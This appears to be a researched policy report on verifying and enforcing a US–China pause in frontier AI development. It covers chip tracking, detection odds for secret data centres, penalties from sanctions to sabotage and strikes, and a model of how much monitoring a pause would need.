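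*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result with a model in which a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The paper's formulas let us calculate how bad losing control must be, as a multiple of the value of winning safely, for a mutual pause to last. The leader in the table has a 73 percent chance of winning if both sides follow the same policy.

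| | Loser gets nothing | Loser gets 30% of the winner's benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal rivals | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| The leader | 0.4 | Always prefers to pause |
| The laggard | 2.8 | 1.65 |

The country that is behind is much harder to satisfy, because it expects to lose if everyone is careful, and cutting corners may be its best chance of winning. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a 2026 study of players in a simulated race, is consistent with this. Benefit sharing should therefore mainly target countries that are behind.

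But a promise to share after winning, like a threat to punish the winner, can't be enforced once a country can dominate the others. The sharing has to begin earlier. For example, countries that are behind could get cheap access to AI services and new medicines during the pause, or part ownership of a joint project. Giving them the means to build the most advanced systems would be riskier, since it would also help them cheat.

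Countries can also reduce what a violator stands to win by making themselves harder to dominate. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends resilience, along with mutual restraint and assurance, as an alternative to threatening preventive war. If a country's nuclear deterrent and power grid could withstand an attack by a more advanced AI, a rival would gain less by cheating and the country would have less reason to fear it.

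## Would a secret AI project be caught in time?

To deter a violation that could win everything, inspectors may need a better than 98 percent chance of finding it in time.

Building the most capable AI takes skilled people, data, algorithms and a lot of computing power. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) identifies computing power as one of the most promising things to check, because developers can't do without it. It also comes from chips, which inspectors can count. Researchers measure it in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

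### Counting the chips

Very few companies can make AI chips. Three firms produce the special memory these chips need, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) judge in *How to Catch a GPU* that inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. In the worst case, governments could halt production.

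For this reason, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international halt to the development of superintelligence. If the host let them in, inspectors could immediately start visiting declared sites, counting chips and installing cameras. Chips that report their own location would make many visits unnecessary, but manufacturers would first have to make them harder to tamper with.

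The chips already sold are a bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest is traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025 despite American export controls. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's computing power. Indictments and investigative reporting provide evidence of nearly 300,000, a little under half of the median estimate, and that evidence often came too late to stop the chips. A treaty might do better, since both governments would have agreed to open their factories and sales records.

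### Finding data centres

Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts of power, or roughly 10,000 H100s. The figure comes from a single study, in which a computer program recognised every data centre in its sample above that size and none below it. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten don't think others can rule out even a site with 100,000 H100s if a government is actively concealing it.

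Electricity records could reveal smaller sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling use about as much power as 20 American homes, day and night. Utilities already find smaller loads. Sacramento's utility gave the police a list of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts, about a seventh of the H100s' load. In British Columbia, the power company used meters on its own lines to cut cannabis growers' electricity theft by over 80 percent.

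Parshall aims for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one site in a secret network within two years. In many scenarios, this would take roughly 30,000 visits a year, about as many as American workplace safety inspectors make.

These figures assume that the authorities want to find the project. If the government itself is cheating, it may control the electricity records too, and its rival would need some independent way to check them.

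### Checking what declared chips do

Most AI chips would probably be at sites that governments declare. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about Plan A, say that about 99 percent of AI computing power is in large data centres that could be declared. Plan A is a 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China agree to regulate AI jointly and check on each other.

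The simplest way to ensure that declared chips aren't used to break the rules is to switch them off and keep verifying that they stay off. That would work today, but nobody could use the chips. If the chips stay on, the data centre can keep a register of every job. Inspectors then rerun a sample of the jobs in a facility that both sides trust, and check that the chips didn't have enough unexplained time for a banned training run. If 10,000 chips run for a year and the register accounts for 98 percent of their time, the unexplained time is equivalent to 200 chips running all year.

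In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report led from the University of Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computing cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart also think most of the methods they reviewed need years of research. One of the quicker options is a secure processor that sits beside each AI chip and checks its work. They estimate engineers could design and test a version in under two years and then add it to existing chips.

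*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), an overview by a self-described non-expert, reports that tools for verifying AI workloads still weren't ready in December 2026. A pause starting now would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* makes a more optimistic case for simple methods, arguing that if inspectors could question employees and examine the hardware, sneaking an unapproved training run past them would be like trying to take off without air-traffic control noticing.

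Money is probably not the main obstacle. Rodriguez and Cox put the cost of the first verification hardware in the single-digit billions, which would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre.

Speed is more of a concern. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that inspectors get no warning if they discover a banned training run only after the developer has trained and copied the model. The register therefore has to reach them while training is still going on.

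### Informers and spies

A secret project also needs people. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), which catalogues 28 possible ways to check on AI research, estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier AI. Inspectors could interview many of them. Governments could also reward informers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It offers them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. AI companies could host permanent auditors, as American nuclear power plants have hosted resident government inspectors since 1978.

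An informer can explain what a building is for, which a satellite image may not show. Using informers needs no new technology, and Scher and Thiergart expect it to work well. But nobody can predict when an informer will come forward. If the Soviet germ-weapons programme employed an average of 10,000 people in the fifteen years before Vladimir Pasechnik defected, it produced one such defector for every 150,000 person-years of work. At the same rate, a project with 500 staff would last 300 years on average before an informer exposed it. Rewards and asylum for informers' families could raise the rate a great deal, though perhaps less in a police state.

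Intelligence agencies already intercept communications, follow money and recruit sources without the other side's consent. Harack and colleagues think these methods reveal a rival's broad activities, such as its investments in chips and power plants, but rarely the details of what its computers are doing. Scher expects AI research to be harder to find than past weapons programmes because it leaves few physical traces.

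### Adding the layers together

A secret project has to escape all of these methods. Suppose each of five methods has a 20 percent chance of finding it. If they fail independently, the chance that all five fail is 0.8⁵, or 33 percent, so the chance that at least one finds the project is 67 percent.

In practice, the failures are likely to be correlated. Good security protects a project from both informers and spies, and a government that lies about its chips will probably lie about its electricity too. In the table, half of all projects are careless and half are careful, but each method still finds 20 percent of projects on average.

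| Each method's chance against a careless project | Each method's chance against a careful project | Five methods, average project | Five methods, careful project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 67% |
| 30% | 10% | 62% | 41% |
| 35% | 5% | 56% | 23% |
| 40% | 0% | 46% | 0% |

A cheat can choose how careful to be, so the last column matters most for deterrence. In the third row, five methods that find more than half of all projects have only a 23 percent chance of finding a careful one. That would be too low to deter cheating even when uncaught cheating is worth only 3.2, which requires a 32 percent chance of detection.

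The methods also have to cover the same violation. If inspectors have a 90 percent chance of catching misuse of declared chips but only a 30 percent chance of finding a hidden site, a sensible cheat will choose the hidden site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore concludes that the overall chance of detection is roughly that of the weakest part of the system. In this example, watching declared chips more closely would add almost nothing to deterrence.

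More methods also produce more false alarms. If each of the five wrongly flags a complying country in 5 percent of years, and their errors are independent, at least one will do so in 23 percent of years.

### Published estimates

Nobody has measured the chance of catching a secret AI project, because no agreement has tested it. The AI Futures Project modelled a Chinese effort to divert chips that begins a year before a deal with the United States. A reader quotes the result in the comments on *Plan A*, the project's list of questions for further work. The project is 80 percent confident that, under competent American enforcement, the effort would obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

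Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who contributed to the scenario, reports estimates that governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips and that a project using the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Epoch AI's tracing covers only 78 percent of chips, so the first estimate assumes that governments can trace many more than Epoch AI has.

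The second estimate depends on how much a shortage of chips slows research. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that having ten times less computing power would make an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, about six times slower. If the same held for each further tenfold cut, a project with 1.5 percent of the world's computing power would advance about 26 times more slowly than one with all of it. The AI Futures Project's range for the slowdown from each tenfold cut is 3.5 to 8 times, which would make the smaller project about 10 to 45 times slower. The group's members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

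How large a secret project could be and how fast it could go both affect the chance of catching it in time. If inspectors have a 10 percent chance of finding a project each year, they have a 19 percent chance of finding it within two years and a 65 percent chance within ten. Limiting the number of hidden chips therefore improves the chance of timely detection by slowing the project, even if inspectors get no better at searching.

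### Research that needs few chips

Research into better algorithms is the hardest activity to detect. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind two AI models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that can reliably detect computing on that scale.

Several of the most important AI innovations give different benefits at large and small scales, and many ideas that do well in small experiments work less well in larger ones. A secret group with a few chips could collect promising ideas but might struggle to tell which ones would work at large scale. Making AI research illegal would also deter most people from doing it. Scher guesses that research effort would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative.

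As AI systems take over more of the research, inspectors will have fewer people to interview, and copies of an AI system are much harder to notice than human researchers. But monitoring AI systems intensively raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people intensively.

Better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. Parshall puts the current rate of improvement at about threefold a year and uses 1.5-fold for a world that restricts AI research. The table shows what each rate would mean for a capability that takes 100,000 H100s today, if the training run stays the same length.

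| Yearly improvement | Time until 10,000 H100s are enough | Time until 1,000 are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 1.5-fold | 5.7 years | 11.4 years |

Satellites can't reliably detect clusters smaller than about 10,000 H100s. If the hardware needed for this capability keeps shrinking at the current rate, satellites would remain a dependable check for about two years. The slower rate assumes that a research ban would slow this decline, but nobody has tried one. Astral Codex Ten accepts that once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, rivals who don't trust each other can no longer make such a deal.

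A stricter limit covers dangerous capabilities for longer but is harder to verify from the start. Some proposals would ban training runs of more than 10²⁷ calculations. Parshall estimates that a run of that size would take roughly 20,000 H100s two years. MIRI's draft agreement sets the limit at 10²⁴, a thousandth as much, which would take about 20 chips over the same period. Neither limit would catch everything. Daley notes that developers can give a model new abilities without another training run by letting it use more computing power when it answers.

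### Better assurance and less consent

Letting inspectors see more would make detection more likely, but governments may then refuse to take part. Coe and Vaynman found that fear of exposing secrets had blocked many earlier arms agreements. Daley argued in the online magazine War on the Rocks in August 2026 that with AI this problem is self-reinforcing.

He considers a deal in which the United States and China declare every large training run in advance. Inspectors checking compliance might ask about chip stocks, network connections and the training itself, and the answers could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do military work. A government that fears this will restrict what inspectors see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the deal in the other country can use that doubt to demand more access, which increases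 the fear of spying. Better AI speeds up this cycle because it can extract more secrets from the same data, including data the other side stored years earlier.

Technical experts can't settle how much doubt is acceptable. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. Daley observes that both numbers were political judgments. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

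Privacy-preserving checks are the main reply. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre whose hardware and software both governments have verified. It would check confidential records for compliance without exposing them. Scher suggests that an AI system could review a company's code and report only possible violations.

Checks like these could persuade a government to join an agreement that it would otherwise refuse because inspections exposed too much.

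Daley wants the inspected country to be able to verify what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He cites recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that leaks could be limited in the same way across a whole agreement against a hostile state. Scher and Thiergart also warn that the protections in existing AI chips may not withstand a well-resourced government. Researchers in both the US and China are interested in the problem. In their joint paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that verification could allow more cooperation on risks that cross borders.

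Even perfect privacy-preserving checks would apply only to chips inspectors know about. They can show that a declared data centre followed the rules, but not that there are no undeclared ones. To rule out a secret data centre, inspectors have to visit places the host never declared, including military sites, where it has the most to hide for reasons that may be unrelated to AI.

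## What penalties could follow a breach of an AI agreement between states?

After finding a secret data centre, the other parties still have to respond before the cheat gets what it wants. The table lists the main penalties researchers have proposed, from mildest to most severe. The last two columns are rough judgments.

| Penalty | How soon it works | What it costs the punisher |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming development | Months | The dangers of a race |
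| Withdrawing shared benefits | Days | Little |
| Chip and trade sanctions | Months or years | Lost trade |
| Switching off the cheat's chips remotely | Minutes to weeks | Its own chips, if the cheat can do the same |
| Sabotage | Days to months | Possible retaliation |
| Military strikes | Hours to days | Possibly a war |

### Going back to the race

The simplest penalty is for the other parties to resume developing AI. This threat is easy to believe, because a country that has just caught its rival cheating will usually want to do that anyway. In the running example, the cheat loses 2.2 from this penalty.

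A country that responds to a breach by resuming its own AI development may be slow to restart if it has switched off its chips and let its researchers go. If the cheat is six months ahead when its rival finds out, and the rival needs three months to restart, the lead grows to nine months. The parties could keep teams and data centres on standby, but then each of them could also cheat faster.

The threat to race in response also becomes less believable as AI becomes more dangerous. If joining the race would add enough to the risk, a country may prefer to come second. A rival that worried less about the danger could then race alone.

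### Withdrawing benefits and trade

An agreement can give its members something to lose. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's draft treaty, which would let members keep using AI chips under supervision. The paper suggests attracting more countries by offering security and access to AI infrastructure.

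Suppose such benefits are worth 0.5 to each party in the running example, and a cheat enjoys them until it is caught. Compliance is then worth 3.0 and uncaught cheating 3.7, so g is still 0.7, but L rises to 2.7, which lowers the required chance of detection from 32 to 26 percent. Cutting off a cheat does little harm to the other parties. But the United States and China can build their own AI, so a penalty that would hurt a small country might hardly matter to them.

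Chip sanctions have a different weakness because they affect only future purchases. If a secret project can finish in six months with the chips it already has, an embargo comes too late. And a threat to stop selling chips deters a country only if the punisher would otherwise sell them. The United States has restricted chip sales to China for years, so it has already used part of this penalty. A treaty could restore it by relaxing the restrictions and letting the United States reimpose them after a violation.

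The companies that sell the chips would object to that. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that Nvidia has already successfully lobbied the American government to remove export controls on its chips.

### Chips that stop working

A penalty built into the chips wouldn't need an embargo. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a "guarantee processor" that would sit beside each AI chip and check what it does. A sealed enclosure would protect both, and the device would disable itself if someone tried to open the enclosure.

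Countries could have the chips either report their activity, leaving the response to governments, or block any job that breaks the agreed rules. Aarne and Petrie ask which kind of agreement would give the first country to defect the smallest advantage. If the chips only report, a country that decides to cheat openly can use them all immediately. If they block banned jobs, the country has to break into them first and may ruin many in the process.

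Suppose a party that breaks the agreement frees only a tenth of its chips. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that having a tenth of the computing power makes AI research about six times slower. A breakout that would have taken two months would then take a year, giving the other parties ten more months to respond.

Countries could also require each other's approval to keep their chips running. If each approval lasts 30 days, a country caught cheating at a random moment could run its chips for another 15 days on average, compared with about 12 hours if approvals last one day. This threat is fairly credible, because the punishing country only has to stop sending approvals.

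A country that can switch off its rival's chips to punish a breach can also threaten to do so in a quarrel over tariffs. Aarne and Petrie worry that whoever designs the guarantee processor could hide a flaw in it and use it to restrict a rival's chips. One of their solutions is to give each device two processors, one from each bloc, and lock the device if the two disagree.

A country might also tamper with the devices during manufacture. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining a random sample of one device in 1,000, which would give inspectors a 63 percent chance of detecting the tampering if 1,000 devices were compromised and a 99 percent chance if 5,000 were. They assume that retaliation by the other parties will deter detectable tampering, so although the hardware can slow cheating, enforcement still depends on those parties being willing to punish it.

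### The terms of MIRI's draft

An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern MIRI's proposed agreement. A country accused of breaking it must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the Council orders a challenge inspection, the country must let inspectors in within 24 hours. A dispute could therefore take up to six days, plus the time the Council spends deliberating.

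If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls "Protective Actions." These include launching cyberattacks on AI projects, seizing chips and bombing data centres.

A challenge inspection requires consensus on the Council, so the United States and China could apparently each block an inspection of their own sites. Neither could block a Protective Action, because any member with "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence may take one, and the Council reviews it afterwards. A Protective Action, the harshest penalty, is therefore procedurally easier to use against a great power than an inspection is.

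Scher and colleagues try to prevent abuse by making force a last resort. Except in emergencies, members must first try measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. An attacker must publicly explain what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and it may not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. The other members promise not to retaliate against an attack that follows these rules.

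The promise is hard to rely on, since the country under attack will have already broken the agreement or been wrongly accused. The attacker is also the one judging the evidence and may get it wrong, as the United States did over Iraq in 2003.

Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, a member can withdraw with 12 months' notice, but during that time it must hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. If it later tries to build superintelligence, the others can still attack it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They mention stronger options that their draft leaves out, such as kill switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's data centres.

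### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Countries can threaten sabotage without any treaty. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one country tries to dominate the others with AI, its rivals sabotage the project. Each country expects this, so none tries. The three think the major AI powers are already in this situation, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

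In their account, a rival would escalate step by step:

1. Spies find out what the project is doing.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly damage it, for example by corrupting the training so that the finished AI performs badly.
3. If that fails, open cyberattacks hit the data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. As a last resort, missiles destroy the data centre.

Sabotage is mainly deterrence by denial, which may not stop a country that loses little by failing. In the example where a successful violation is worth 100 and compliance 2.5, suppose sabotage stops nine attempts out of ten. An attempt then has a 10 percent chance of gaining 97.5 over compliance, or 9.75 on average. To deter it, each failure must leave the country about 10.8 worse off than complying, more than four times what the pause is worth to it.

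Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find the idea promising because, unlike a race, it slows everyone down. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, say it would require countries to agree on red lines they can monitor, know how to sabotage each other's projects, and be willing to do so, perhaps repeatedly.

Red lines are hard to draw for AI because it has no equivalent of a missile launch. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are most worried about AI that improves itself with little human help. But AI companies already use AI in their research, so a rival would have to decide how much is too much. The three want governments to explain in advance which projects they would attack and how they would escalate. That would make misunderstandings less likely, but it would also show a cheating state how far it could go without being punished.

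A rival also has to see what the project is doing. Barnett and Scher point out that security would have to be strong enough to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing the AI, but weak enough for other governments to spy on the project and sabotage it. No company would aim for that level of security, and a better-protected project might cross a red line unnoticed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply that large projects are hard to hide from spies. They also suggest that AI inspectors could eventually check a project without revealing its secrets.

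Better security would also make escalation more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if cyberattacks and secret sabotage stopped working, only missile strikes would be left, and deterrence would become dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect that strikes would rarely be necessary, and they recommend building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. This makes the threat of a strike more credible, but the remote location may matter little to a country whose data centre has just been bombed.

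Even a successful strike might not achieve much. Suppose a country's stock of AI chips triples every year, and a strike destroys 90 percent of it. If the factories keep delivering on schedule, the country is back to its old total in about seven months. The government could also give the surviving chips to the country's best project. If the leading company had a quarter of the country's chips, a strike destroyed half of every company's chips, and the government gave the leading company 90 percent of what survived, that company would end up with 45 percent of the original total, nearly double what it had before the strike.

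A country could spread its chips over many sites or bury them to make them harder to hit. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang answer that building a large data centre underground would take several times as long, and that saboteurs could still get at its power supply, suppliers and staff. Their argument is good if a government waits until the last minute to protect its chips, but weaker if it starts early.

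### Plan A and the destruction of data centres

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario, would deliberately make data centres easy to destroy. As Forethought describes it, the United States would put almost all of its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would need regular "continue" messages from the other country to keep working. If either country broke the deal, the other could stop sending the messages and destroy its rival's data centres. The plan calls this "mutually assured compute destruction."

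The penalty has to be fast because the plan lets the world's computing power grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, while governments hold back progress in software. If the deal collapsed, AI could use all that computing power to improve itself. Forethought assumes that each tenfold increase in computing power makes this self-improvement about five times faster. Improvement that would have taken a year in 2030 would then take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

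Even a few days' delay in detecting or punishing a violation could therefore be too long. The violating state might copy its AI to other sites before the missiles arrived, or might have secretly disabled the shutdown mechanism months earlier.

Forethought is most worried that if one country cheated, the other would decide not to punish it. In nuclear deterrence, the expectation of retaliation discourages a country from striking first. In Plan A, the same expectation discourages a country from punishing a cheat, because the cheat would destroy the punishing country's data centres in return. China would have an extra reason to hesitate, because in 2040 it would have a little over half as much computing power as the United States, but only a tenth as much if both sides lost everything except their stored chips.

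Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, answered some of these objections in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He expects the public to spot violations quickly, because data centres would publish records of their activity in real time. He also thinks the penalty should hurt whoever imposes it, since otherwise countries would destroy each other's chips over trade disputes. He thinks they should do so only to prevent something worse.

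The threat to destroy a rival's data centres applies to fewer violations as economies come to depend on AI. Suppose a country puts the harm of losing its own data centres at 5 and the harm of being dominated by its rival at 100. Suppose also that destroying the rival's data centres would prevent domination but lead to the loss of its own. The country should act if it sees more than a 5 percent chance of being dominated. If its data centres become so important that the harm of losing them rises to 30, it should wait until the chance is above 30 percent.

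Kokotajlo accepts that a bluff might fail. He imagines a new American president who believes superintelligence is now safe and lets companies go ahead. Other countries have doubts, but they are "too chicken to blow up the data centres." He thinks this outcome would still be better than the present race, because the world would have gained several years to work on safety.

Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres automatically when they detect a violation. That would solve the problem of states being unwilling to order the strike, but a false alarm could wreck both economies. A 1 percent chance of a false alarm each year would add up to about 7 percent over seven years.

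Other critics doubt that a single enormous penalty is enough. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling smaller disagreements. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning on the job, which American regulators consider dangerous. The two presidents threaten and yell at each other until they agree to ban it. The critique compares this to a "regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis" and doubts that governments would agree to this. It adds that radar can detect a missile launch, but experts would probably disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous.

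One of the scenario's authors replied that even a loosely structured deal would be better than none, and invited suggestions for better rules. In the interview, Kokotajlo said that countries could use tariffs or other ordinary pressure in smaller disputes. MIRI's draft goes further by listing intermediate penalties and who can call for them.

Governments could also make a fast breakout harder by having fewer chips. Forethought leans towards limiting the number of chips and letting software improve slowly, so that a cheat would have less hardware to exploit. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes destroying many existing chips and the factories that make them, and estimates that rebuilding and training advanced AI again would take 10 to 20 years. One of the scenario's authors agrees that this might work as well as Plan A, but warns that a hidden stock of 100,000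 chips would give a cheat a bigger advantage if nobody else had many.

### Who would punish a great power?

The United States and China could probably enforce an agreement against most other countries if they worked together, but no higher authority could enforce one against them. Both can veto sanctions in the UN Security Council, and few other countries could hurt either of them without hurting themselves more. The Netherlands could withhold chipmaking machines and Taiwan could withhold chips, but both would lose major customers, and Taiwan might also risk its security. In practice, each great power would have to punish the other.

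Both countries have nuclear weapons, so a strike on a data centre in the other's territory could start a nuclear war. Suppose a country values such a war at −1,000. If it does nothing, it will lose the AI race, which is worth −98 in the example with a prize of 100. If it strikes and avoids war, the two countries return to an even race, worth 1.0. Striking is better only if the chance of war is below about 10 percent.

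That assumes the country is certain it would lose if it did not strike. If it thinks the cheat has only a 10 percent chance of winning everything, and that the two will otherwise end up in an even race, it should strike only if the chance of war is below about 1 percent. A threat of force is therefore most credible when the danger is obvious and close, but by then it may be too late to act.

### What the United States and China have agreed

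As of December 2026, the United States and China have no agreement limiting the development of advanced AI, and so no agreed penalties. Their governments held a first round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but their statement did not provide for inspections or penalties.

The two countries also think about AI differently. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* notes that Xi has urged China to gain advantages in AI but has not described it as a race to be won or lost, and that leading Chinese developers think less about artificial general intelligence. If China doesn't expect anyone to win everything, it has less reason to cheat, but also less reason to accept foreign control over its chips.

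*Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that China will feel desperate enough to accept Plan A. It puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and notes that China is ahead in many other technologies, including robots and batteries. The author who replied conceded that China would have less reason to want a deal if it were catching up, but thought the United States would then have more.

American sceptics expect China to sign an agreement and then cheat. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that courts would largely make American companies comply, while the Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. If so, American violators would face penalties at home and abroad, but Chinese violators would face them only abroad. The institute cites as evidence Germany's conduct under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's under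 arms control agreements. China also has reason to doubt the United States, which abandoned the Iran nuclear deal while Iran was complying.

Wagman (2026), a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a narrower agreement could work without trust. Wagman suggests that the two countries agree on early warning signs, such as a rapid increase in the amount of research AI does by itself to improve AI, and on which work must slow or stop when those signs appear. This would give them clearer red lines, but they would still have to choose a penalty for crossing one.

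Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for slowing the most advanced AI development, first within companies, then among companies and governments, and eventually worldwide. Wagman considers the last step by far the hardest. Kokotajlo reported in 80,000 Hours that Plan A's authors put the chance of governments adopting it, or something like it, at 5 to 20 percent.

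## How much monitoring would a pause in AI development need?

Two countries that agree to pause AI development need to monitor each other enough to make cheating unprofitable, but not so much that the cost of monitoring makes them prefer racing to pausing. Gan, who supplied the payoffs in the running example, built a model to find out whether any level of monitoring meets both conditions and, if so, how long that remains possible.

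In the model, a leading country and a follower six months behind it pause work on AI capabilities for 36 months, but continue safety research and keep installing chips. Either country may secretly continue developing its AI. As before, a country that cheats returns to the race if the other finds out within the response window, and otherwise keeps its gain.

### The least that deters and the most that both will pay

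Gan measures monitoring by m, the average number of findings per month that inspectors would make against a country that was cheating. Divide each month into n short intervals, each with a chance m/n of a finding. The chance that inspectors find nothing in w months is then (1 − m/n)ⁿʷ, which approaches e^(−mw) as the intervals get shorter. So the chance of detection within a window of w months is

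p = 1 − e^(−mw).

A cheat gets T if nobody finds out within the window and D if somebody does. Complying is at least as good if

C ≥ e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × D.

Subtracting D from both sides gives C − D ≥ e^(−mw) × (T − D), and taking logarithms gives

**m ≥ ln[(T − D)/(C − D)] / w**.

With T at 3.2, C at 2.5 and D at 1.0, the logarithm is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. Gan starts with a window of 12 months, so m must be at least 0.383/12, or 0.032 per month. At that rate, inspectors have a 32 percent chance of catching a cheat within the window, the same figure as in the deterrence condition. But they would take 31 months on average to find a violation.

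The other limit comes from the participation condition. If each unit of m costs each country k, complying pays C − km and staying out pays D, so both countries join only if

**m ≤ (C − D)/k**.

Gan sets k at 27, which makes the upper limit 1.5/27, or 0.056. An agreement can work with any m between 0.032 and 0.056, and both countries prefer the lowest. At 0.032, monitoring takes up 0.86 of the 1.5 that the pause is worth to each country, leaving 0.64.

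Putting the two limits together shows how long the response window has to be:

w ≥ k × ln[(T − D)/(C − D)]/(C − D) = 27 × 0.383/1.5 = 6.89 months.

With a shorter window than this, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the countries gain from the pause.

### Why the window shrinks

The window against a cheating follower is the time it would need to catch up with the paused leader. Gan's starting value of 12 months comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months but that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped.

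China takes longer to catch up than the length of the American lead because it makes much of its progress by training on the output of American models and using American algorithms. In Gan's model, this copying closes 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month, so it adds less progress as the gap narrows. At first, copying accounts for 81 percent of China's progress. Near the end, China has to rely on its own research, which runs at only 13 percent of the speed the United States could manage at the same level.

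The capability gap stays the same during the pause, but both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. By month 24, the follower could therefore do its own research four times as fast as at the start, and would catch up much sooner.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Least monitoring that deters | Value of the pause after paying for it |
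|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring. With these numbers, the agreement can hold only until month 18.9, when the window falls to the critical 6.89 months.

If a treaty keeps one detection standard throughout a pause, that standard will eventually be too loose. Suppose inspectors must find any violation within a year. If the follower starts cheating in month 12 and inspectors find out ten months later, they have met the standard, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month earlier. The parties could tighten the standard over time, or schedule development to restart before the time available to catch a violation gets too short.

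### What moves the date

| Change | Last date at which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't start |
| Restarting takes one month | Month 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | Month 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | Month 25.5 |

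Month 31.8 is as far as the model goes, because after that the pause is due to end before a cheat could catch up.

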